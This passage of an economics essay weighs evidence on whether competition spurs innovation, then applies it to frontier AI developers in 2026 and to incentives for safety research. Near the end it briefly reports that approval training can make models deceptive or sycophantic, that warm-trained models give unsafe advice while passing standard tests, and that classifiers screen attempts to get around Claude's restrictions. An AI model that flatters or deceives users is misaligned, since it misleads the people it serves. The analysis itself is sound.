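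Hashmi's earlier drafts make this explanation less persuasive. A 2005 draft supported the inverted U. In his 2011 working paper, he found that American innovation rose with competition, and explained this by assuming that American industries were the more neck-and-neck, the reverse of what he concluded in 2013. In the 2011 paper, the average productivity gap between firms and their industry's leader was 0.49 in both countries. The explanation can account for either result, depending on which country's firms are closer together, so it needs strong independent evidence about those gaps.

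The working paper covered 7,789 firms in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001, or 2,756 industry-years. Its method also allowed for more variation in patents than a Poisson model does, so neither a small sample nor the Poisson assumption explains why its result differed from the British one. Hashmi used various measures of foreign competition as instruments in 2011 and exchange rates in 2013. The direction of the relationship may therefore depend on which changes in competition a researcher studies.

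Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, also found a positive relationship in American manufacturing. Over more than two decades, technology advanced faster in more competitive industries, whether measured by patents or by productivity growth. Because both measures gave the same result, a quirk of patenting is less likely to explain it. But productivity growth isn't a pure measure of innovation either, because it can also come from firms cutting waste or inefficient firms closing.

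### The largest research spenders, and Brazil

Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2025) also found an inverted U, using R&D spending rather than patents to measure innovation. They studied the companies that spend most on R&D worldwide, with data from 2007 to 2016, and used instruments for competition. The inverted U differed between manufacturing and services, and the effect of competition also differed between established companies and new entrants.

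These companies resemble large technology firms more than those in the 1970s British sample do. But Cincera and colleagues took them from a 2017 ranking of R&D spending, which would leave out any company that had given up on research by then. The theory attributes the falling part of the curve to discouraged laggards, and this sample probably contains too few of them.

In Brazil, the result depended on how broadly industries were defined. *Is there an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in Brazil?* (Pinheiro and Sousa, 2025) found an inverted U among Brazilian companies when it used narrow sectors to measure competition. With broader sectors, innovation rose steadily with competition. A broad sector averages the margins of firms that may not compete with one another, so that average is a poorer measure of the competition any one firm faces. The British study also used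 a broad classification, with only 17 industries for the whole sample.

Pinheiro and Sousa also found that spending on tangible assets, such as new equipment, peaked at a lower level of competition than other innovation activities did. So even within the same companies, a peak in one kind of spending doesn't show whether or where another kind would peak.

### Shape, size and location

An inverted U appears in more than one country and with more than one measure of innovation, so it is probably not just an accident of the British patent data. But it is not a general law, because Correa's results for 1973 to 1982, his later work with Ornaghi and the broader Brazilian classification all show innovation rising with competition. I trust the rising part of the curve more than the falling part, although Hashmi's 2013 result is an exception.

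For most British industries, the effect was small. Within one standard deviation of the mean level of competition (0.93 to 0.97), the preferred curve is never more than about 10% below its peak, but it falls much further at the extremes of the data.

| Competition | Average margin | Expected patents compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 13% | 70% lower |
| 0.93 | 7% | 6% lower |
| 0.947 | 5% | at the peak |
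| 0.97 | 3% | 10% lower |
| 0.99 | 1% | 31% lower |

The steep ends of the curve depend on few observations. Gelman notes that there is little data at high levels of competition, where patents in just a couple of industries determine the downward slope. The size of the drop, 31%, is therefore much less certain than whether there is some downturn.

The peak's location is less certain than the consistent British estimates suggest, because those estimates all use the same firms and assume a quadratic. In Gelman's hinge model on the logarithmic scale, the point where the two lines meet, which isn't exactly the peak, had a 90% interval from 0.82 to 1.05, wider than the range of the data. By contrast, nearly all the quadratic curves he simulated peaked within the range of the data, so much of the apparent precision comes from the choice of curve.

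The British peak of 0.947 also can't be carried over to other countries. In Hashmi's 2011 data, average competition was 0.76 in American industries, a profit margin of 24%, compared with 0.95 in Britain. If the British curve applied in America, the average industry there would produce less than a thousandth of the patents it would produce at the peak, but American and British firms had similar average numbers of citation-weighted patents, 5.5 and 6.7. Some of the difference in margins may come from how the two studies measured costs, which is another reason not to treat 0.947 as a universal threshold. An industry's profit margin alone doesn't show whether more competition would increase or reduce its innovation.

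## Do level rivals and laggards respond differently to competition?

An inverted U in the data could have causes other than the one the two-firm model proposes. A more direct test of the model is whether competition affects level rivals and laggards in opposite ways.

### Technology gaps in British industries

Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction that the average gap between firms widens as competition increases. They calculated how far each British firm's productivity fell below that of the most productive firm in its industry, as a share of the leader's productivity, and averaged these shortfalls across the industry.

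The average gap rose with competition. The coefficient was 2.86 (standard error 0.40) with year effects only, and 0.94 (0.42) when industry effects were added. On the smaller estimate, an increase in competition from 0.93 to 0.97 goes with a gap about 0.04 wider, which is small compared with the average gap of about 0.49. Aghion and colleagues found the increase surprising, since one would expect fierce competition to narrow the gap by driving out the least productive firms.

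The causation could also run the other way, with a wider gap between firms raising measured competition. The measure is based on the industry's average profit margin, in which every firm counts equally. If one firm pulls ahead and takes business from five others, its margin rises while theirs fall, which can lower the average and make the industry look more competitive.

The model also predicts that the inverted U peaks higher, and at a stronger level of competition, in industries that are more often neck-and-neck. Aghion and colleagues report that industries with a below-median gap had more patents at every level of competition and a steeper curve. Their estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are less clear.

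| Term | Year effects only | Industry and year effects |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 183.81 (58.99) | 424.46 (69.5) |
| Competition squared | −96.35 (31.01) | −222.9 (36.9) |
| Competition × gap | 1.43 (2.48) | 3.82 (2.66) |
| Competition squared × gap | −1.30 (2.59) | −3.84 (2.78) |
| Joint p-value of the two gap terms | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two gap terms let the curve vary with the size of the gap. Neither is significant alone, but they are jointly significant, so the curve probably does vary. However, the last term is negative, so the curve bends slightly more where the gap is larger, the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues describe.

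The table may be mislabelled. Its title includes the phrase "neck-and-neck split", so "gap" may stand for an indicator of below-median gaps. In that case, neck-and-neck industries have about 18% more patents at the peak and a slightly steeper curve, as Aghion and colleagues write. But their peak comes at a competition level of 0.944, compared with 0.952 in other industries, and the model predicts the reverse. Part of the prediction fails on either reading, although the difference between those two levels is too small to mean much.

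American data don't support the prediction. According to Liebman and Reynolds (2018), in *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection*, Hashmi found no statistically significant difference between neck-and-neck industries and others in how competition relates to innovation. This is worse for the theory than his failure to find a peak. A smaller share of neck-and-neck industries in America could explain the missing peak, but not why those industries respond to competition as others do.

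### Foreign firms entering Britain

Better evidence comes from *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2009), which studies how British firms responded when foreign companies set up new production sites in their industry. The paper starts from the idea that a firm near the best technology in the world can survive a strong entrant by innovating. A firm far behind is likely to lose whether it innovates or not, so the threat of entry gives it less reason to try.

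They followed 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 1993. For each industry and year, they measured entry as the share of employment in newly arrived foreign firms, and distance from the frontier by comparing the industry's output per worker with the same American industry's. About a fifth of the observations were less than 3.5% behind the American industry, and another fifth were at least 50% behind.

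Foreign companies may choose to enter industries where they expect local firms to do badly, which would distort a simple comparison. The study therefore used European and British policy changes as instruments for entry, much as the 2005 study did for competition. The next table shows the estimated effect of raising the entry rate by half a percentage point (one standard deviation).

| British industry's distance from the American frontier | Change in incumbents' annual productivity growth |
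|---|---|
| Close (10th percentile) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Median | +0.7 percentage points |
| Far (90th percentile) | −0.6 percentage points |

These effects are large relative to average productivity growth, which was about 1% a year. The pattern was the same whether the instruments were the European reforms, the British ones or both.

Productivity can also rise because a firm copies the entrant, so the study looked at the patents of 174 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange as well. Entry again had a more positive effect close to the frontier, and the estimates imply a negative effect in industries far enough behind. If firms were mainly learning from the entrants, those furthest behind should have gained most, because they had the most to learn. Industries further behind also grew faster in general, which counts against the explanation that advanced firms might gain more from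 entry because they are better at absorbing new knowledge.

New British-owned firms had no detectable effect on incumbents' productivity or patents. Their plants were about a tenth the size of foreign entrants' plants in the same industry, and few of these firms brought advanced technology. This fits the theory, since incumbents near the frontier had little need to innovate to stay ahead of such weak rivals.

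The entry study supports the idea that firms respond according to their chances of winning, but it isn't quite a test of the two-firm model, because its laggards are whole British industries behind American ones rather than firms behind a rival in their own industry. It comes closest to a comparison within industries in a check where the results were stronger for incumbents that were more likely to be industry leaders.

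Competition in the two-firm model also differs from foreign entry. It reduces the profits of firms that stay level, while a foreign entrant may drive a firm out of business. Aghion and colleagues tested whether the effect of competition measured by profit margins also depended on distance from the frontier, and found no significant difference for either productivity or patents. The data therefore show the predicted pattern for entry but not for the kind of competition on the horizontal axis of the inverted U.

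### A laboratory test

In an experiment, researchers set the strength of competition themselves, so they can separate its effect from its causes. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had people act as firms. Players could pay for research, and a success moved their firm's technology up one step. As in the two-firm model, lower profits for level firms meant stronger competition.

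In the experiment, stronger competition significantly increased research by level firms and reduced it by laggards. The reduction was clearest when the players had a short time horizon. That makes sense, because a short game leaves a laggard little time to draw level and then take the lead. Its main reward is then the profit of a level firm, which competition reduces. The experiment also reproduced the composition effect, with firms spending less time level when competition was stronger.

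These results are the clearest evidence for the mechanism, but they show only that people facing the model's rules and payoffs respond roughly as the theory predicts. They don't establish whether firms in a real industry face such payoffs, and managers also have to consider shareholders, lenders and rivals whose technology they can't see.

### Chinese imports in Europe and America

China's growing exports caused a large increase in competition that affected some industries much more than others, which let economists study its effect on innovation. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) found that it increased innovation in Europe, while *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that it reduced innovation in the United States.

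The European study covered firms in twelve countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, firms' patents rose by 3.2%, computers per worker by 3.6% and productivity by 2.6%. Firms also cut jobs, and those with few patents shrank more and closed more often than the others. Employment fell first, while the largest effect on patents came three years later, which is about how long new research might take to produce results.

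For a cleaner test, Bloom and colleagues used the removal of textile and clothing quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. For reasons that went back decades, the quotas had covered some products far more than others, including 77% of cotton fabrics but only 2% of wool fabrics. Chinese imports of the affected products more than tripled. The estimated effect on patents was larger than in the simple comparison, though only weakly significant.

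Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, argue that Bloom and colleagues' patent result comes from adding one to every firm's patent count before taking logarithms. Bloom and colleagues did this because many firms had no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. The added one matters because patents were falling towards zero throughout the data, as many recent applications were still pending, and the firms most exposed to China had fewer patents to begin with. Campbell and Mau show the effect of adding one with averages for textile firms.

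| Textile firms | Patents per firm, 2000 | Patents per firm, 2005 | Fall | Fall after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously protected by quotas | 0.72 | 0.042 | 94% | 39% |
| Other | 1.97 | 0.11 | 94% | 63% |

Patents fell by the same percentage in both groups. Adding one to the patent counts makes the fall look much smaller among the firms that lost their protection, as if Chinese competition had encouraged them to innovate.

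Bloom and colleagues also used a statistical method that can handle zeros, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in that check. The original coefficient on Chinese imports was 0.40. Using actual patent counts changed it to −0.15, and allowing for separate shocks in each country and year changed it to 0.12, but neither estimate was significant. When Campbell and Mau also removed controls for each detailed industry, as the original paper's description required, the coefficient became −0.73 and was significant. The sign depends heavily on which controls are included, so the European data give no good reason to think Chinese competition either raised or lowered patenting. This criticism doesn't apply to the findings on computers and productivity.

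Autor and colleagues found that patenting, sales, profitability and research spending all fell in US industries with more import competition. Patenting fell more among firms that were initially less profitable and less capital-intensive.

Distance from the frontier doesn't explain why the American and European results differ. The entry study used American industries as its frontier because they usually had the best technology. If firms closer to the frontier respond to competition by innovating more, American firms should have responded more positively than European ones, but in the published results they responded less positively. There may be little difference to explain, though, because the corrected European patent estimates aren't reliably positive.

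How far behind a firm is may explain more about differences within each country. Weak American firms reduced their patenting most, and European firms with few patents were more likely to shrink or close, as expected if competition discourages laggards. But the same pattern would appear if weaker firms ran out of money for research and had to cut projects they still considered worthwhile.

These studies are also a poor test of how level rivals behave. Bloom and colleagues write that European firms had a large technological lead over China, so most of them faced cheaper but less advanced competitors. They suggest that Chinese imports may have encouraged innovation by making old products less profitable, which freed workers and equipment to develop new ones. Imports from other rich countries had little or no effect on innovation, although the escape-competition argument would predict a larger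 response to them because their firms were much closer in technology.

Imports can also affect research without increasing competition, because firms buy foreign parts and materials. Liebman and Reynolds found that higher American tariffs on finished goods coincided with more patenting until the late 1980s, which suggests that protection from competitors may have helped. In the 1990s, lower tariffs on imported parts and materials appeared to increase patenting. A study that counts all imports as competition can therefore mix two influences unrelated to a firm's technological position.

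### A leader with one close rival

Two studies of the computer industry examine whether a close rival makes a leader do more research, a question the two-firm model leaves out. Both estimate models of how firms in a particular market invest and compete.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied the market for PC processors, where Intel led and AMD was its only serious rival. They estimated that product quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because Intel would have charged more.

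A processor lasts for years, so a company selling one has to compete with the chips its customers already own. A monopolist that stopped improving its chips would soon have few buyers. This weakens Arrow's replacement effect, because the monopolist's existing profit would shrink even if it didn't innovate. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. The result suggests that a durable product can give a leader enough reason to innovate even without a close rival, and that adding a rival may do more to lower prices than to speed up research.

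The estimate comes from a simulation, since nobody has observed the same industry without AMD, and its accuracy depends on how well the model describes buyers' decisions to upgrade. The 4.2% difference is also small, so it is better evidence that AMD didn't greatly boost innovation than that AMD seriously harmed it.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied a different decision, when to adopt a new generation of hard disk drives. Between 1981 and 1998, the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Established firms were slower to switch than new entrants, even though switching cost them less and an early move could discourage rivals from entering the new market.

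But sales of the new drives would partly replace established firms' sales of old ones. Igami estimated that this explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and entrants. Arrow's replacement effect outweighed Gilbert and Newbery's incentive to enter the new market before a rival, even though Igami found that incentive strong.

The threat of being overtaken by one close rival can speed up a leader's innovation without making the leader as quick as a newcomer. The size of this effect depends on how much the new product would reduce the leader's existing sales. Intel's customers had to replace their old chips with something, and an improved chip gave them a reason to do it sooner. The disk-drive makers, by contrast, were still earning money from drives that the new ones would displace.

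## What kind of competition do frontier AI developers face?

In the two-firm model, the effect of more competition on research depends on how far apart the firms are, how strongly they already compete and how easily a laggard can copy the leader. Public data on frontier developers measure the gap between firms fairly well, the ease of copying only roughly and the strength of competition very poorly.

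### How far apart are the developers?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for how capable a model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between then and mid-2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

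In some of those changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4, or about one every three or four months.

The leads were also small. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is about two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty in its estimate for a single model is much larger than two points. GPT-5.5 Pro's range is 158 to 170, so some of the changes of leader may not have been real.

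The next table shows each developer's best score by June 2026 and its gap to the leader, converted into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
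| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 11 |

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level and everyone else was about five months or more behind. But the leading group changes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index of AI models, ranked Google seventh among developers in early September. By 17 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the third-best model on that index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

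Which company is ahead also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering. A bank and a software company might reasonably disagree about which developer leads.

The leading developers are therefore close to neck-and-neck in the model's sense. In the model, more competition increases innovation as long as firms are level more than a third of the time, but it's harder to tell whether the developers meet that exact condition. The leaders are seldom level if a two-point gap is enough to win over customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic may be level most of the time if it takes six points. Nobody has measured how big a gap customers care about, and a developer may also have a better AI model in-house than the one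 it sells.

Google's return also differs from the model, in which a laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. A developer that can jump from seventh place to the leading group, and perhaps past it, has more to gain, so strong competition should discourage it less. Meta doesn't seem discouraged either. It hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report from autumn 2026.

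### How strongly do they compete on price?

The price of a given level of capability is falling quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was then less than three months old.

This fall in price is weak evidence about competition, because the cost of producing the same result was probably falling too. If a developer's costs drop by 85% and it cuts its price by 85%, its margin as a share of the price stays the same.

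Price cuts on new models are more informative. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (small units of text) that a customer sends to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million that the model produces, which is 20% less than for the weaker model it replaced. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut prices to win market share from Anthropic.

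OpenAI also advertises the difference. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison isn't quite like for like, since OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a different one, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

Yet Anthropic sold more in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of about $17 billion to OpenAI's roughly $10 billion. Customers evidently don't see the two companies' models as interchangeable, or few would pay extra for Anthropic's. Each company can therefore raise its price somewhat without losing all its business.

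A shortage of computing power may also weaken price competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer without spare computing power can't serve a rival's customers, so it gains little by undercutting that rival.

A few big buyers may have bargaining power. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

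### Why the Lerner index fails here

The usual measure of competition, one minus the Lerner index, is meant to summarize this mixed evidence in one number, with 1 meaning that firms sell at cost. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. That is a margin of −109%, which gives OpenAI a value of 2.09, more than twice the value for perfect competition.

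Anthropic's value in the table depends on which profit figure one uses. The company published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for a public share sale. The table uses its results for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| Profit figure | Profit or loss | One minus the Lerner index |
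|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus computing and infrastructure only | $7.3 billion | 0.55 |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6 billion | 0.90 |
| Operating profit | −$0.7 billion | 1.04 |
| Net profit | −$80.7 billion | 5.96 |

The net loss is almost meaningless for this purpose because about $72 billion of it is a charge Anthropic recorded when investors' notes and similar claims on its shares rose in value with the company. The British industries in the 2005 study ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. One of the two operating figures puts Anthropic near the uncompetitive end of that range, and the other puts it beyond the competitive end.

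In the theory, pricing power depends on the cost of serving one more customer, but company accounts also include the cost of developing the next model. A developer could therefore earn a wide margin on every sale and still appear to have no pricing power, because it spent more than that margin on research. British manufacturers' accounts had the same flaw, but it matters much more for a company whose costs are twice its revenue.

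OpenAI may be losing money because rivals prevent it from charging enough to cover its costs, or because it is investing in models and customers it expects to profit from later. To tell which, one would need to separate the cost of answering customers' requests from the cost of training new models.

The first row of the table gives a rough idea for Anthropic. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Even if all of that went on serving customers, 45% of revenue would be left before staff and other costs. If some of it went on training, the margin on sales would be wider. Anthropic therefore looks more like a company with considerable pricing power than one selling at cost.

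Changes in the measure over time are just as misleading. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and a year later, while its costs grew more slowly. Its operating margin therefore rose from −184% to −4%, and the measure fell from 2.84 to 1.04. Taken literally, that fall means competition collapsed, even though the lead kept changing hands during the year.

OpenAI's figures are also uncertain. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

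### How easily can laggards copy?

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

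These lags reflect the followers' own research as well as their copying, so they don't measure the model's copying rate, *h*. No one can observe how far behind the followers would be without that research. A four-month lag means that followers are where the leaders were four months earlier. It doesn't mean that they draw level every four months, because the leaders keep advancing.

The most direct form of copying is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The firmest evidence of it comes from researchers who published what they did. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used those examples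 to train a model made by Alibaba.

Claims of copying on a much larger scale come mainly from the companies whose models were copied. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against people linked to Moonshot.

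The Information, a technology news site, then reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train their latest models. The Indian Express's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* gives 17 October as the release date of DeepSeek's model, about six weeks after Astra came out. If the report is right, some of Astra's abilities reached a rival within weeks.

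The claim of copying may not be right. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that the report of copying relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to confirm it. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. American developers also have an interest in blaming copying for their rivals' progress, which people in the Chinese industry attribute partly to better algorithms.

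Leaders can make copying harder, but the copying rate in the model is fixed. Anthropic says new defences cut the data that distillers collected from its models by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's sources, the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. One leader's defences may therefore do little to slow followers if another leader is easier to copy.

A follower can also choose not to copy. In 2023, ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

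Nearly all this evidence is about Chinese followers. It is of little help in judging how fast OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn from one another, which matters more for competition among the leaders.

### A much larger prize

Investors expect leading developers to become very profitable. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time it published its accounts, and that OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies were making operating losses, so these valuations depend on future profits.

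A lead may also be worth more in AI because it could help a company extend that lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company plans to have its AI systems automate its research and expects its business to lose to rivals if this fails. The two-firm model limits a lead to one step, but if better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small gap might widen until followers could no longer close it.

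In the model, a larger prize leads both firms to do more research, but it also changes the shape of the curve relating innovation to competition. The shape depends on *h*/√π₁, the copying rate divided by the square root of the leader's profit. With a copying rate of 0.6 and a leader's profit of 0.5, innovation rises with competition throughout. If the profit is four times as large, the curve is an inverted U. If it is twenty times as large, innovation falls with competition throughout, as it does without copying, because firms then do so much research of their own that copying hardly matters.

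That calculation holds the cost of research fixed, but frontier research is also extremely expensive, and the curve's shape depends on the size of the prize relative to that cost. If both are a hundred times larger than in other industries, the curve has its usual shape.

### What the model predicts for capability research

The leading developers are close together, overtake one another often and probably still earn a good margin on what they sell. The model predicts that stronger competition under those conditions would make them do more capability research. It predicts that followers would do less, although copying and the chance of jumping ahead would weaken that effect. The industry as a whole is therefore more likely to be on the rising part of the curve than the falling part.

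This prediction is weak. There is good evidence that the leaders are close, but the strength of competition has hardly been measured, and a large enough prize could reverse the result. The model also has only two firms, while at least nine developers are within about a year of the frontier. Gilbert and colleagues found that adding firms can affect innovation differently from making two firms compete harder.

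The speed of recent progress doesn't confirm that close competition speeds up innovation either. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use "reasoning" methods, which have a model work through a problem before it answers. The lead changed hands often in the same period, so competition may have helped. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that same September, and the new technique could have caused the acceleration even if OpenAI's rivals had been far behind.

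## Does the escape-competition argument apply to safety research?

The escape-competition argument applies to safety research only if a safety advance raises a developer's profit above that of equally advanced rivals. That extra profit must also grow as competition strengthens, or more competition won't lead to more safety research.

Suppose two AI developers are level and, like the washing-machine makers, each earn $45 million a year where competition is mild and $10 million where it is fierce. One of them then makes its model safer. The value of this to the developer depends on how customers respond.

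| Customers' response | Profit, mild competition | Profit, fierce competition | Gain, mild | Gain, fierce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all choose the safer model | $100 million | $100 million | $55 million | $90 million |
| A few do, adding $5 million either way | $50 million | $15 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Nobody notices | $45 million | $10 million | nothing | nothing |

Fierce competition strengthens the incentive to do safety research only if nearly all customers choose the safer model. A rival's price cuts then matter much less, because those customers won't leave for a cheaper but less safe model. If only a few customers care about safety, the research still raises profit a little, but no more when competition is fierce than when it is mild. If no customers notice the difference in safety, the developer still has to compete on price and must escape that competition some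 other way, probably through capability research.

### Three kinds of safety research

Research that makes a model more reliable or harder to misuse can meet this condition, because customers notice the results. For example, Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are separate AI models that screen prompts for attempts to get around Claude's restrictions and check its answers. A company that uses Claude to talk to the public doesn't want it to reveal trade secrets or produce hate speech. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the software company Salesforce strengthened its relationship with Anthropic partly because its own customers in finance and health care thought Claude was more secure than its competitors.

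Some safety research also improves capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the technical safeguards and calls it an effective way to teach models beneficial behaviour. It also makes models better at following instructions, so customers would want it even if they didn't care about safety. The escape-competition argument therefore applies to it almost as well as to capability research.

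But competition rewards a developer for pleasing users, which isn't quite the same as making a model safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that too much training for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear). A developer competing hard for users might keep training for approval past the point where it makes the model safer.

Other research mainly prevents harm to people who aren't customers. Research on "unlearning", for example, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. A bank that uses the model gains almost nothing from this. The benefit goes to the people the weapon might have killed, few of whom would have paid the developer for protection. Bengio and colleagues add that current unlearning methods are unreliable and can damage a model's other abilities. The developer could then earn less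 after the advance than before it, in which case wanting to escape competition is no reason to do the research.

A single method can protect both customers and outsiders. The classifiers that stop Claude from revealing a company's secrets can also stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. Outsiders then get some protection because customers paid for it, but only to the extent that the same method solves both problems.

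### What weakens the incentive

Buyers find it hard to tell which model is safer. Developers know what problems came up in training and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Public test scores don't supply the missing information. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than models without this training to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests.

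If buyers can't tell a safer model from one that its developer merely calls safe, they have no reason to pay more for the safer one. They will soon notice if a model often invents facts, but a month's trial is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in ten million conversations. Competition therefore probably encourages research on common, visible faults more than on rare and serious ones.

Rivals can also copy published safety methods. Anthropic has published constitutional AI, its method of training a model on a written list of principles. According to Kahn, Anthropic itself took some of Claude's principles from rules that Google DeepMind had published for a chatbot of its own. Copying benefits the public, since a method protects more people when several developers use it, but the developer that paid for the research loses its advantage sooner.

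Another problem is that many of the harms fall on third parties. When someone uses AI to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the developer may lose nothing. Suppose a research project costs $20 million, prevents $200 million of harm to outsiders and brings in $5 million of extra profit. The project is worth doing, but the developer would lose $15 million on it.

Solving one of these problems wouldn't solve the others. With perfect safety tests, a hospital could choose the model that best protects its patients' records, but it still wouldn't pay much to protect strangers from a cyberattack.

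### The case for competing on safety

Anthropic's founders thought a developer could make safety a commercial advantage, which its rivals would then have to match. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* warns that competitive races could lead companies to release untrustworthy systems, and says a key goal is to speed up safety work relative to other AI research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, called for "a race to the top on safer AI", according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*.

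The plan relies mainly on business customers. A safety information sheet that Anthropic wrote for them presents constitutional AI as a way to align its models with "human and business values". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, made the same case to WIRED: "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). That is probably true of products that are unsafe for the buyer, but it's less clear that buyers will pay to make a product safer for other people.

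Anthropic's sales are weak evidence that safety is profitable. A late-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25%, though OpenAI disputed the figures. But Kahn attributes Anthropic's success largely to its models' better performance on tasks businesses care about, especially coding. He says most businesses were willing to pay more for slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as the gap between models narrows.

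If two models write code equally well, a bank can choose the more secure one without giving up coding ability, whereas it might accept weaker security to get a much better model. Close competition on capability could therefore increase the reward for safety research whose results customers notice. It could also lead customers to choose on price, and the sales figures don't show which effect is stronger.

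A company could gain customers through a reputation for safety even if they can't judge its research. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon. Some consumers evidently liked the decision, but a public refusal is much easier to notice than a better method for detecting deception, and people who download a free app may never pay for it.

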